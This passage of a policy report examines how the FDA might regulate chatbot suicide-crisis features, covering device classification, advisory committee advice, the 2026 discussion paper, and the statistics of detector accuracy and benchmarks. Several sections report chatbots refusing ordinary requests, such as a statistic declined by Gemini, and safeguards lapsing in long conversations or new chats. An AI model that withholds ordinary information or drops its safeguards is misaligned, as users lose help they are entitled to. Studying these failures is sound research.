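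A device that uses generative AI can get 510(k) clearance. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a clearance that the company UpDoc received in December 2025 for a narrow function that a clinician supervises. MedTech Dive later reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, which is hard to reconcile with that clearance unless UpDoc's product was not yet on sale.

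The FDA could also require premarket approval because a missed crisis may end in death. However, it put Apple's atrial fibrillation notification in Class II, even though a missed case may end in a fatal stroke, because it thought testing and labelling could control the risk. The same contact alert might therefore be in Class II in the United States but Class IIb or III in the EU, where Rule 11 gives much more weight to the worst likely outcome.

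De Novo would work only if the FDA believed it could write special controls that keep a suicide-risk detector reasonably safe. That depends partly on whether a company can measure how many crises its detector misses, and the large chatbot companies have published little about that.

### What the FDA's advisers wanted

The committee discussed a hypothetical device, a chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression who were not in therapy. In the FDA's summary, the hypothetical patient was often tearful because of stress and had consistently refused therapy, but was willing to try software. At the time of the discussion, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, none of which used generative AI for a mental health condition.

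Committee members wanted a health care professional to examine the patient before prescribing the chatbot and to make a plan with the patient in case the symptoms got worse. They also suggested a "single tap" button for reaching more support, including the emergency services where appropriate. Gemini's crisis panel already works much like this. The patient decides whether to press the button, so in suggesting it the members did not endorse software that contacts someone by itself.

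Members said the main risks included missed or misread signs of harm. They wanted trials to count false negatives, meaning crises that the device fails to detect. After launch, the maker should watch for falling performance and overuse, and should give patients and clinicians a clear way to report harm.

Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association told the committee that people often ignore alerts that come too frequently. She was talking about dashboards for monitoring patients, but a friend who has responded to two false alarms may also be slow to answer the next alert.

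The FDA then asked what would change if patients could buy the chatbot without a prescription. Committee members considered this considerably riskier, especially if the software also diagnosed people. According to the FDA's minutes, they thought AI systems could not yet reliably do everything diagnosis required, including detecting suicidality. That opinion is a year old and predates the current models. But a contact alert in ChatGPT would be available without a prescription, so the committee's demand for stronger evidence would apply to it.

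Members were even more cautious about patients aged 21 and under, and expressed strong discomfort with letting them use such a device without a clinician. This concern applies only partly to alerts for parents, because an alert provides no therapy and its purpose is to involve an adult.

The committee did not draft special controls for crisis features, but its advice and the controls on Apple's notification suggest what the FDA might require for a contact alert:

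- a study of missed crises and false alarms among people like the eventual users;
- evidence that contacts understand that receiving no message doesn't mean the user is safe;
- enough qualified reviewers for the number of flagged conversations;
- new tests after significant updates;
- a plain description of what the alert can't do, with crisis contacts beside it.

The staffing requirement comes from an exchange about companies that promise human oversight and then hire too few people. Chase Chick, whose company has a licensed counsellor step in when a user may be at risk, told the committee that regulators must require enough licensed professionals for the volume of users. OpenAI says its Trusted Contact reviewers are trained, and it aims for a review within an hour. Under Chick's standard, it would also have to show that the reviewers were licensed and that it could realistically meet the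 one-hour target on a busy night.

### The dispute over products that keep changing

A company can test a pacemaker and then build thousands of copies, but a chatbot may be running on a different model by the time its trial ends. Speakers at the meeting disagreed about what the FDA should do about this.

Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer group, wanted makers to analyse drift, meaning gradual changes in a system's behaviour, before the FDA authorises a product. He thought the agency too often approves products first and looks for problems later. He also warned that a company could use the authorisation as a defence when an injured person sought redress. This concern is strongest for premarket approval, because the Supreme Court held in 2008 that such approval can block many claims under state law. The court had decided in 1996 that 510(k) clearance generally does not.

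Diana Zuckerman doubted that anyone, especially an understaffed FDA, could properly evaluate a constantly changing system. She considered the 510(k) route inappropriate for AI mental health tools and wanted randomised trials for both De Novo and premarket approval.

Leo Celi and his MIT colleague Hilel thought a single review was the wrong model. They asked the FDA to make companies provide a technical interface through which independent researchers, clinicians and patients could test each system with simulated crises. Their method uses invented personas in a laboratory, so it exposes no real patient's data. Nicholas Jacobson, who led the development of Therabot, would leave continuous testing to the developers and have the FDA audit how they do it.

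Abrams is right that drift should be addressed before approval, but no premarket study can examine a model that doesn't exist yet. The FDA could instead ask a company to prove that its monitoring works. For instance, the company could secretly give its testers a version with deliberately weakened crisis replies and show that they catch the problem before release. The MIT proposal would add a check by people with no stake in the result. It would suit trained replies better than contact alerts, because a test with simulated users can show whether an alert is sent but not whether a real friend reads it and calls.

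Makers could reduce the problem by testing crisis detection separately from the conversation, which an arrangement like Therabot's allows. Jacobson told the committee that Therabot used a classifier to spot crisis risk and offer ways to get more help, and people reviewed all the messages during the trial.

### The August 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a broader plan, set out in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. This is a discussion paper, so it does not change policy or specify what evidence companies should submit. The FDA also left open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out the plan.

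The FDA proposes to judge risk on two scales. One is the activity of the software, and the other is the harm that could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on the activity scale:

1. Non-directive information, such as a score for the risk of future heart trouble.
2. Action-directing information, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
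3. Action under the supervision of a health care professional.
4. Fully autonomous action.

The actions the FDA means include assigning a diagnosis and prescribing medicine. The scale of the possible harm can matter as much as the type of action. Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even with the same supervision.

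Several refinements are directly relevant to crisis features. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an output can direct someone to act even without words such as "should", and that adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't necessarily make it less directive. The FDA is also considering whether tools for patients are riskier because patients are less able to spot a mistake. For software that decides when someone needs more care, the agency would count both too little escalation, which delays help, and too much, which causes anxiety and unnecessary care and may gradually destroy trust.

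The FDA's approach sets a better standard than the one Anthropic and OpenAI have set themselves. Both companies accept false alarms in order to miss fewer crises. That choice may be right, but under the FDA's approach they would have to measure the false alarms and defend the trade-off.

The FDA is considering an approach to testing generative AI that it describes as "inspired, at a high level, by how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed" (Axios, *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*, 2026). The maker would begin with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test cases. One proposed element covers how well the software recognizes urgent danger, including how long it takes to escalate as a conversation develops and whether it offers false reassurance. Another covers long conversations and repeated runs, where a chatbot may give a good answer once and a bad one later.

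The maker would then confirm the results under more realistic conditions. It might run the software on old patient records, use trained actors as patients or ask clinicians to judge real cases. In a shadow deployment, the software works on live cases but nobody acts on its output. That would suit a contact alert quite well, since OpenAI could record the alerts it would have sent and have clinicians examine them. But if a clinician in the study saw someone in danger, the team would have to act, and the test would no longer be a pure shadow deployment. The FDA does not expect every device to need a prospective clinical study, in which researchers enrol people and then follow them.

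Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, observes that these two stages are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do. She also finds a gap in the plan. Makers normally derive a test's pass mark from a specification of what the product must do, but the FDA doesn't explain how to write that specification for a product with endlessly varied outputs. It is easy to specify that the banner must appear when a user writes that they intend to kill themselves, but much harder to specify every acceptable reply to the same message.

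The FDA also suggested voluntary master files for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. A developer could give the agency confidential details of a model's training data, known failures and safeguards, and a device maker could refer to that file with the developer's permission. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use. A start-up that built a crisis detector on one of OpenAI's models would benefit most. OpenAI could put the details of its own model straight into an application.

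The paper has separate questions for agentic systems, which can plan and carry out several steps or use other software. One proposed test is whether such a system stops for human approval before it does something irreversible. Trusted Contact follows a fixed sequence rather than making its own plan, but the test makes sense for it too, because nobody can take back a message that has told a friend about a suicidal crisis.

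### Where the four functions would go

The FDA's two scales don't determine whether software is a device. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) calls that question a threshold issue that the agency left open. The FDA acknowledged that some or all of the generative AI functions now appearing in health care may be outside its focus, but didn't say which. Covington adds that it is unclear how the two scales relate to Classes I to III.

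If the FDA did treat the four crisis features as devices, they would probably go in these places:

| Function | Activity | Harm from a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Trained reply | Starts as non-directive information; becomes action-directing when it urges the user to call a crisis line or the emergency services | Severe |
| Helpline banner | Between non-directive and action-directing, depending on how strongly it urges a call | Limited for a false alarm; possibly severe for a miss, though the reply may still offer help |
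| Safety summary | No clear place, because it informs another part of the software rather than a person | Possibly severe, through the replies it influences |
| Contact alert | Action-taking, with human review | Severe |

The trained reply can change position during a single chat. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes the FDA's concern about conversations that grow more directive as they continue. Testing only the opening answers would miss this shift. OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards were less reliable in long chats.

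The paper might not cover the banner. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the FDA's definition of generative AI as models that produce "derived synthetic content" such as text or images. A classifier that only sorts conversations doesn't produce such content. That wouldn't exempt it from device law, but the FDA could assess it with the methods it already uses for other AI software.

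The contact alert doesn't quite match either of the action-taking categories. It isn't fully autonomous, because a human approves each message. The FDA's supervised category requires a health care professional, and OpenAI describes its reviewers only as trained. Messaging a friend is also much less clinical than prescribing a drug. Still, the alert is the only one of the four functions that acts outside the chat without waiting for the user, so it should rank highest on the activity scale.

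### Comments on the paper

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The deadline for comments was 19 October.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two scales but objects to the FDA turning them into a new classification system or an automatic trigger for a particular route to market. It asks for objective criteria with worked examples, because two makers might otherwise describe similar products differently. A reasonable person could put the contact alert in either of two categories, which supports the Chamber's concern.

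The Chamber also fears that sharp boundaries would tempt companies to design products to avoid a category instead of reducing the risk. For example, if a user had to press a button to send the alert, the alert might no longer count as action-taking, but someone too unwell to press it would lose the protection.

The Chamber also wants the FDA to confirm that having safeguards does not by itself decide whether software is a device, a request that could matter more to chatbot companies. This would stop the agency from treating ChatGPT as a device merely because it has a suicide safeguard. It wouldn't do much to keep Trusted Contact from being treated as one, because that feature's design offers far more evidence of its purpose.

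Health care providers were more concerned about who would be blamed. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that provider groups wanted technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, because makers are best placed to evaluate their own tools. This argument is even stronger for crisis features in ChatGPT, since usually no doctor is involved. The AMA, a doctors' association, took a position few would oppose, calling for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports innovation.

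The hardest choice in the paper is whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this trade, arguing that a study before launch tests one version of a model, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells regulatory and engineering services to makers of medical AI, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome. Lenz doubts that the FDA will make the trade, because the agency has offered similar flexibility before and been reluctant to use it.

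Relying on monitoring instead of early testing makes more sense for a banner than for an alert. If a new banner appears too often, the company can see the problem in its data and fix it within days, and most users will only have had to click it away. Monitoring is a poor substitute for early testing of alerts, because each mistake may expose a secret or leave someone without help. It also depends on what the company can find out afterwards, and the company may never learn how a flagged conversation ended.

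A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the paper would inform future guidance. Covington warns that formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA issued a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance followed years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy by deciding individual applications. The first company to submit a crisis feature might therefore greatly influence the rules for everyone else.

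### Duties after authorisation

The FDA's Quality Management System Regulation requires the maker of an authorised device to document the design, investigate complaints, check suppliers and test changes before releasing them. For Claude's banner, one of those suppliers would be ThroughLine, which provides the directory of helplines. If a number in the directory no longer works, showing it won't help the user, however accurate the classifier is.

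RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that device industry groups have argued these rules are enough to monitor AI products. But Lenz points out that the regulation calls for renewed verification when a maker changes the design, and an AI system's performance can decline without any such change. For example, teenagers may adopt new slang for suicidal feelings, which an unchanged classifier will start to miss. Regular testing on recent conversations would catch this, and the FDA could require it as a special control.

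Manufacturers must also report harm to the FDA, though a report is not an admission of fault. Under 21 CFR Part 803, a manufacturer generally has 30 calendar days to report after learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to do so if it happened again. The deadline is five working days if the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public.

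If Trusted Contact were regulated as a medical device and a software error stopped OpenAI from sending any alerts for six hours, the company would probably have to report the failure to the FDA. It would have to do so even if every user was safe, because a repeat might contribute to a death. No device rule currently requires such a report.

Deaths would be harder to handle. A company usually sees only that an account has become inactive, and would have to learn of the death from a relative, a journalist or a lawsuit. It would then have to decide whether the feature might have contributed. A classifier's failure to flag a clear statement of intent would probably warrant a report. If the user had never mentioned suicide, there would be little to suggest that the feature had failed. Because so many ChatGPT users are at risk, some will die even if every feature works as designed, so the number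 of reports alone couldn't show whether a product was dangerous.

The reports would still give outsiders data they lack today, because the FDA publishes device reports in a searchable database, with personal details removed. Researchers could look for repeated failures across companies, such as alerts that arrived too late or banners that failed in one language.

A maker needs a new FDA submission before it makes a product change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. It can avoid repeated submissions for changes it expects to make if the FDA approves a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) in advance. The plan describes the changes, how the maker will test them and what the risks are.

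Predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) suit products whose changes are fairly predictable. Hall Render notes that generative AI may change in ways that are hard to specify beforehand, through a new foundation model or a rewritten prompt. Innolitics' author once described a PCCP to the FDA's advisers as getting "your tests pre-approved". That would work well if the FDA accepted a fixed set of tests for an unknown future model, but a PCCP is supposed to describe the changes as well as the tests, and saying only that a better model will replace the current one gives little detail.

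### What happens when a company replaces its default model

Suppose a company replaces its chatbot's default model but doesn't change the classifier that triggers its helpline banner. The banner appears whenever the classifier scores a message at 0.80 or higher. A message that scored 0.83 before the change will still score 0.83 afterwards, so rerunning the company's old test messages through the classifier should give the same results.

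The company also needs to test the classifier with the new chatbot model, because the conversations may change. A warmer model may encourage people to reveal more, and a classifier that reads both sides of a chat will also receive a new style of reply. Another reason to test the two together is that the FDA wants to assess the final product that people use. The company should ask clinicians to label a fresh sample of conversations and compare the classifier's judgements with theirs. If the classifier's performance has fallen, the company can adjust its threshold or retrain it without changing the chatbot.

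A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) might allow the company to retrain the classifier on new expressions, provided that the retrained version missed no more crises than the approved one on a test set the developers had never seen. If it failed, the company would keep the approved version.

The trained reply has no comparable boundary, because the same weights, the billions of numbers a model learns in training, produce every answer. Engineers can't copy the old model's way of answering a suicidal user into the new model, but they can train the new model on the same examples and test the result. Because a fix may alter other answers too, each round of retraining calls for new tests.

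Even a clean test result leaves some doubt. Suppose the company runs 3,000 independent simulated crises on the new model and finds no dangerous reply. By a common statistical rule, the highest failure rate still consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is about 3 divided by 3,000, or 0.1%. Applied to the rough estimate of 1.8 million ChatGPT users a week who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, that would be:

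0.001 × 1,800,000 = 1,800 people a week.

The true number could be zero. It could also be higher than 1,800, because simulated users may differ from real ones. The same statistical limit applies to a classifier, but the company can keep adding evidence on a frozen classifier for as long as it is in use. The company has to collect much of the evidence on the trained reply again with each new default model.

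A contact alert would survive a change of default model about as well as the banner would, because its classifier and human reviewers are separate from the model that answers the user. Safety summaries would be only partly protected. The company could freeze the model that writes them, but the new default model would read them and might give them more or less weight than the old one did.

A company could make the trained reply easier to control by sending every flagged conversation to one approved, rarely updated model, much as OpenAI already reroutes some sensitive chats. But the new default model would still handle any crisis the classifier missed, and the approved model would become outdated. Newer models encouraged suicide outright less often in Transluce's simulations, so a rule that kept the approved model unchanged for too long could leave the people at greatest risk with a worse chatbot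 than other users have.

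## Measuring how well a detector finds people at risk

Anyone who tests a crisis detector has to decide what counts as a correct flag. A flag could count as correct if the user stated suicidal thoughts in the chat, if a clinician judges that the user is in danger now, or if the user attempts suicide in the following weeks. A detector may do well by one of these standards and badly by another, so a regulator learns very little from a company's report of "95% accuracy" unless the company says which standard it used.

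### Choosing what to detect

Each target needs its own reference standard, which is the method that testers accept as giving the right answer.

The reference standard for whether a user expressed suicidal thoughts in a chat is a careful reading by clinicians. Several clinicians separately read the same conversations, without knowing which ones the detector flagged, and mark those in which the user expresses suicidal thoughts. They have to read unflagged conversations too, to find the cases the detector missed.

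To judge whether a user is in present danger, a clinician has to speak to them promptly, usually using a structured tool such as the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, rather than rely on the transcript alone. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a primer by Saltz and Leibowicz for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, explains that people can move towards a crisis and back again within a single conversation. If the clinician calls two days later, a correct flag may look like a false alarm, much as late ECG patches made Apple's heart notifications look less accurate.

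To test whether a detector predicts later suicide attempts, researchers have to follow users for weeks or months and check hospital and death records, which requires users' names and consent. Nonfatal attempts that aren't treated in hospital don't appear in those records. Alerts can also distort the count. If an alert prompts a friend to call in time to prevent an attempt, the flag will look like a mistake in the records.

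Clinicians often disagree about the same text. In *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), clinicians rated the severity of suicide risk in simulated conversations, and pairs chose the same level only 65.7% of the time, compared with 83.9% for self-harm. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026), 50 clinicians sorted written cases into four levels of urgency, and pairs agreed 63.1% of the time.

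A detector's score against one clinician's ratings therefore depends partly on which clinician the company chose. Weilnhammer and colleagues sensibly collected five to eight ratings for each case and accepted either level as correct when clinicians were split between two neighbouring ones.

### Why a rare target produces so many false alarms

A detector can have high sensitivity (it flags most people at risk) and high specificity (it doesn't flag most other people) and still raise mostly false alarms. Its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flags that are correct, depends heavily on the share of users at risk, which is small in a general-purpose chatbot.

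OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is 1,500 people in every million. A detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99% would find 1,350 of them and miss 150. It would also wrongly flag 1% of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people. The sensitivity and specificity here are assumptions and don't describe any company's product.

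PPV = 1,350 ÷ (1,350 + 9,985) ≈ 12%.

About seven in eight flags are wrong, even though the detector correctly clears 99% of people who are not at risk (its specificity). If specificity rises to 99.9%, false alarms fall to about 1,000 and the share of flags that are correct (the PPV) rises to about 57%.

The next table scales both cases to the 1.2 billion weekly users that OpenAI reports. It assumes one flag per person per week, five minutes for each review, and 30 hours of reviewing per employee per week.

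| Per week, 1.2 billion users | 99% specificity | 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk whom the detector flags | 1,620,000 | 1,620,000 |
| People at risk whom it misses | 180,000 | 180,000 |
| False alarms | 11,982,000 | 1,198,200 |
| Cases for human review | 13.6 million | 2.8 million |
| Reviewers needed | about 37,800 | about 7,800 |

OpenAI needs to review only users who have set up Trusted Contact. If 1% of users had done so and they resembled everyone else, the company would need about 380 reviewers in the first case and 80 in the second.

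Human review acts as a second test. If reviewers confirmed 95% of the real cases and rejected 90% of the false ones, then with a detector at 99% specificity, they would approve about 1,283 correct alerts and 999 mistaken ones per million users. This would raise the PPV from 12% to 56%, but the share of at-risk people found would fall from 90% to 85.5% because reviewers would reject some real cases.

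The results also depend on whether a company counts errors per message or per person, because a classifier that reads every message has many chances to make a mistake about the same person. If someone sends 50 harmless messages in a week and the classifier has 99.9% specificity per message, the chance of at least one false alarm that week is 4.9%, assuming errors are independent. That is about five times the false-alarm rate in the table's worse column.

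A PPV of 12% may be acceptable for a helpline banner, which most people can dismiss, but it would be very hard to defend for alerts sent to friends and parents. A company could reasonably set a low threshold for the banner and a much higher one for the alerts. A regulator would then need separate accuracy figures for each.

### What clinics have learned about predicting suicide

Researchers have tried for decades to predict which patients will harm themselves, but their predictions have been poor. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies covering 35 million records. Most of the models used health records to predict suicide or hospital-treated self-harm.

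In cohort studies, which follow a whole group of patients, models built to predict suicide had a sensitivity of 45%, meaning they missed more than half of the people who died by suicide. Their specificity was 95%, but only 6% of the patients they flagged later died by suicide.

Such models can be compared by their positive likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate. This is how many times more likely a model is to flag someone who will have the outcome than someone who won't. The clinical models had a ratio of about 10. Spittal and colleagues calculated that, at this ratio, 17% of flags would be correct among people recently discharged from hospital after self-harm, about 2% of whom die by suicide within a year. In the general population, where the yearly rate is about 0.01%, only one flag in a thousand would be correct.

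The hypothetical chatbot detector with 99% specificity has a likelihood ratio of 90. Even if a company could predict suicide that well, fewer than one in a hundred flags in the general population would be followed by a suicide within a year. The earlier PPV of 12% therefore applies only to detecting statements of planning or intent.

Studies of self-harm in young people show that a model can score well overall and still miss many of those at risk. Researchers often report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a random person with the outcome higher than a random person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. *Predictive Performance of Machine Learning for Suicide in Adolescents* reports a pooled AUC of 0.79 for self-injury without suicidal intent, but a sensitivity of only 51%, meaning that the models missed about half of the cases.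 *Can machine learning predict non-suicidal self-injury?* (Wen, Luo and Wang, 2026) reports a similar AUC of 0.83 for models that combine several methods.

The make-up of the test group can also make a model look better than it is. Case-control studies recruit many people who have the outcome and compare them with people who don't. In the analysis by Spittal and colleagues, models that predicted self-harm had a sensitivity of 82% in case-control studies but 46% in cohort studies. Chatbot benchmarks that consist mostly of crises might well exaggerate performance in a similar way.

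Spittal and colleagues concluded that the models are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. Only three of the 53 studies were at low risk of bias. In one study they cite, the 5% of mental health patients with the highest scores accounted for 48% of suicides over the next 90 days. That concentration of risk might justify offering those patients something cheap and harmless, but a service that helped only them would still miss more than half of the deaths.

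The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England, published its self-harm guideline in 2022. According to the University of Manchester's *Clinical guidelines on risk assessment*, NICE tells clinicians not to use risk tools and scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment. It tells them to focus on what the person needs to stay safe.

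NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide* applies this advice to all mental health practitioners in England and calls the continued use of fixed risk categories "unacceptable". It reports that 80% of the people who die by suicide while in contact with mental health services had been rated as low or no risk at their last contact. This figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because if clinicians rate nearly everyone as low-risk, most deaths will come from that group even if the ratings are somewhat informative. The studies in the University of Manchester's *Risk assessment scales, categories and tools should not be used* are more persuasive. In one, most scales did no better than the judgement of clinicians or patients, and some did considerably worse.

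Seyedsalehi and Fazel, in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, object that NICE's review included very little evidence and drew conclusions that were too definite. That is a fair criticism of how NICE reached its advice in 2022, but the much larger analysis by Spittal and colleagues has since supported the advice.

The guideline is for clinicians and doesn't govern chatbot companies, but a company that claimed its classifier could predict suicide would be promising something that NICE tells clinicians not to attempt with a risk scale. The same concern applies to safety summaries. Calling a person "high-risk" in a summary would be the kind of fixed label that NHS England rejects. It is better to record facts, such as that the person wrote on Monday about wanting to die, and OpenAI describes its summaries as factual.

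### Why a statement is easier to detect than an attempt

When someone writes that they want to die, the evidence is in the text, and a clinician can check the detector's result the same day. A suicide attempt is harder to predict because it depends partly on things that haven't happened yet, such as an argument or a visit from a friend. NHS England points out that many people who act on suicidal impulses had no plan to do so even minutes earlier, so a classifier could not have found one in their chats from days before.

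However, detecting statements about suicide, the easier target, leaves out some of the people who most need help. If someone never mentions suicide to the chatbot, a detector of statements is correct not to flag them. A company could truthfully report a sensitivity of 95% even if most of the users who later attempted suicide had never triggered a flag. The company should therefore describe the product as detecting statements about suicide, and should not promise that it will identify everyone at risk.

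Indirect statements fall in between, because the evidence is in the text but readers may interpret it differently. In *VEILED-SH*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2026) built a set of 10,003 messages with indirect signs of distress, mostly from Singaporean sources. Practitioners told them about youth slang such as "sewer slide" for suicide, which a classifier trained on plain English might not recognise.

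Three peer supporters and three clinicians labelled the same 30 messages for what the writer intended, why they wrote and how a helper should respond. On average, two people in the same profession chose labels that overlapped by only about half. Tan and colleagues then built an automated profile of each practitioner's judgement and used the profiles to grade five AI systems.

The scores depended heavily on which practitioner set the standard. GPT 5.6 Terra's replies fully met the standard in one peer supporter's profile 90.5% of the time, but met the standard in another's only 64.8% of the time. Part of the gap arises because some profiles demanded more than others. Even so, a company that could choose its own expert could report either figure for the same product.

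### How chatbots perform in independent tests

Most tests examine what the chatbot writes. They are useful for judging how it was trained to reply, but they reveal little about the separate classifiers that trigger helpline banners and contact alerts.

The triage study by Weilnhammer and colleagues comes closer than most to measuring sensitivity. They wrote 112 cases at four levels of urgency, turned each into a message from a user or a relative, and asked 15 chatbots how soon the person needed care. The chatbots rated the urgency too low in 23 of 415 emergency trials (5.5%), each time recommending an urgent assessment within 24 to 48 hours instead of an immediate one. When judged against the clinicians' own ratings, the rate was 8.1%.

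Of the chatbots' 786 wrong answers, 763 rated the case as too urgent. The chatbots correctly classified only about 20% of the cases that needed an assessment within a week. Their stated confidence was high in all 23 missed emergencies, so a company couldn't use it to decide which cases need review.

These results are encouraging, but the 415 trials reuse only 28 emergencies, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.8% to 15.9%. The messages also contained every fact the chatbot needed, in a median of 564 words, whereas a real user in crisis may write one vague line and wait for a question.

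Chatbots differ widely in how well they ask such questions. Vowels and colleagues ran 125 combinations of models and settings through 200 simulated conversations of up to 20 turns. Clinical judgement scores averaged 99.8 out of 100, so there was almost no difference between models on this measure, and a regulator who looked only at it would conclude that almost every model was safe. Scores for exploring the risk averaged 79.9 and ranged from 22.1 to 93.1.

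The researchers also used an AI model, GPT-4o, to play their simulated patients, and they checked its realism only against real users from studies that had excluded people at risk. The comparison therefore doesn't show how closely GPT-4o resembles a suicidal person.

*DistressBench* shows that recognising distress and avoiding harm are not enough for a good reply. The median model met 94.5% of the clinicians' criteria for avoiding harm and 82.5% for identifying the crisis, but only 46% for calming the situation. One model, Llama 4 Maverick, met just 20.2% of the identification criteria. However, the clinicians agreed least about identification, because some thought a reply had to name the distress and others thought it could show understanding in other ways.

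Every conversation in DistressBench involves someone in distress, so the benchmark can't measure specificity. A program that flagged every conversation would score perfectly on detection.

A high rate of refusal can be just as hard to interpret. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) reports how often several systems directly answered 30 questions related to suicide. GPT-5.1 answered directly 67.6% of the time on average, compared with 11.3% for Ash, the wellness chatbot. Ash may be safer with dangerous questions, but it may also withhold ordinary information. Saltz and Leibowicz describe an earlier study in which Gemini would not give the number of people who die by suicide in the United States each year.

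### What happens in longer conversations

The most direct comparison between chatbots and clinicians concerns long conversations. In *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026) inserted 400 statements, some expressing suicidal thoughts, at different points in psychotherapy transcripts and synthetic conversations. They then asked 49 models and eight clinicians to identify which statements expressed suicidal thoughts.

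The study measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines sensitivity with PPV. The clinicians averaged 0.86 both at the start of a conversation and after 200 turns. Every family of models scored lower as the conversation got longer, but eight of the nine proprietary models still scored higher than the clinicians at 200 turns.

The content of the conversation mattered more than its length, and the largest drop came when the earlier text was adversarial. Repeating the instructions reversed most of the drop in therapy conversations. This favours a separate classifier that receives fresh instructions with each message over a chatbot that must detect a crisis while carrying on a long conversation.

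The F1 scores can't be applied to real traffic, because F1 depends on how common suicidal statements are. The imaginary detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would score 0.94 on a test in which half the statements were suicidal, but 0.21 if 0.15% were.

Safeguards can also fail when a user starts a new conversation. Common Sense Media, a child safety nonprofit, tested Claude's live app in January and February 2026 for its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), using accounts that represented teenagers. Within one conversation, Claude responded well to signs of a crisis and kept directing testers to help. But after testers opened a new chat, it sometimes gave information it had refused to give minutes earlier. The testers didn't measure how often this happens. OpenAI built safety summaries to prevent this kind of failure.

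### The companies' own scores

Anthropic's results show how much a score can depend on the length of the test. In its December 2025 post on users' wellbeing, Anthropic reported these rates of appropriate responses to conversations about suicide and self-harm:

| Test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Conversations of several turns | 56% | 78% | 86% |
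| Continuing real conversations that older models may have handled badly | 36% | 73% | 91% |

Opus 4.1 did almost as well as its successors on single messages, but it failed nearly half the time in longer conversations. A regulator who accepted only single-message tests would have seen little difference between Opus 4.1 and a much safer model.

The last test was more realistic than most because it used real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button. But people who press that button may not resemble other users. Anthropic also ran the tests without Claude's usual system prompt, so the live product may behave differently. Anthropic did not report the sensitivity or specificity of the classifier that triggers the helpline banner.

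OpenAI published figures for an October 2025 update. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the share of suicide-related responses that followed the company's rules rose from 77% to 91%, which cut failures by about 60%. KTNV's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can now better respond to conversations about self-harm* reports that clinicians who examined difficult cases found 52% fewer problematic answers than with the older GPT-4o. The clinicians' figure is more convincing because it didn't come from an automated grader.

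OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) adds two scores for the same update. The share of replies without forbidden content rose from 87.4% to 93.3% in tests of self-harm intent, and from 80.5% to 89% in tests of requests for instructions. OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic, so the 93.3% score doesn't mean that 6.7% of suicidal users received a harmful answer. The tests checked only for forbidden content, and DistressBench shows that a reply can be harmless without being much help.

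The results from May 2026 are even harder to use. OpenAI said that its safe-response performance in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones, but it didn't publish the starting points. A 50% improvement could take a model from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%, and a regulator would treat those products very differently.

Outside experts have little to check these figures against. Saltz and Leibowicz reviewed the public policies of the leading AI companies and found that few clearly document how they detect a crisis or measure success. At a Partnership on AI workshop that OpenAI hosted in March 2026, participants broadly agreed that it was not enough for companies to evaluate their own systems by their own standards.

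### What a device regulator would still need

None of this evidence would be enough to support an application for a suicide-risk detector.

| Source | Most useful part | What it lacks as device evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | A miss rate for emergencies, checked against clinicians' ratings | Real users, and enough separate emergencies to compare groups of people |
| DistressBench | Separate scores for recognising a crisis and acting on it | Conversations without distress, real users, and languages other than English |
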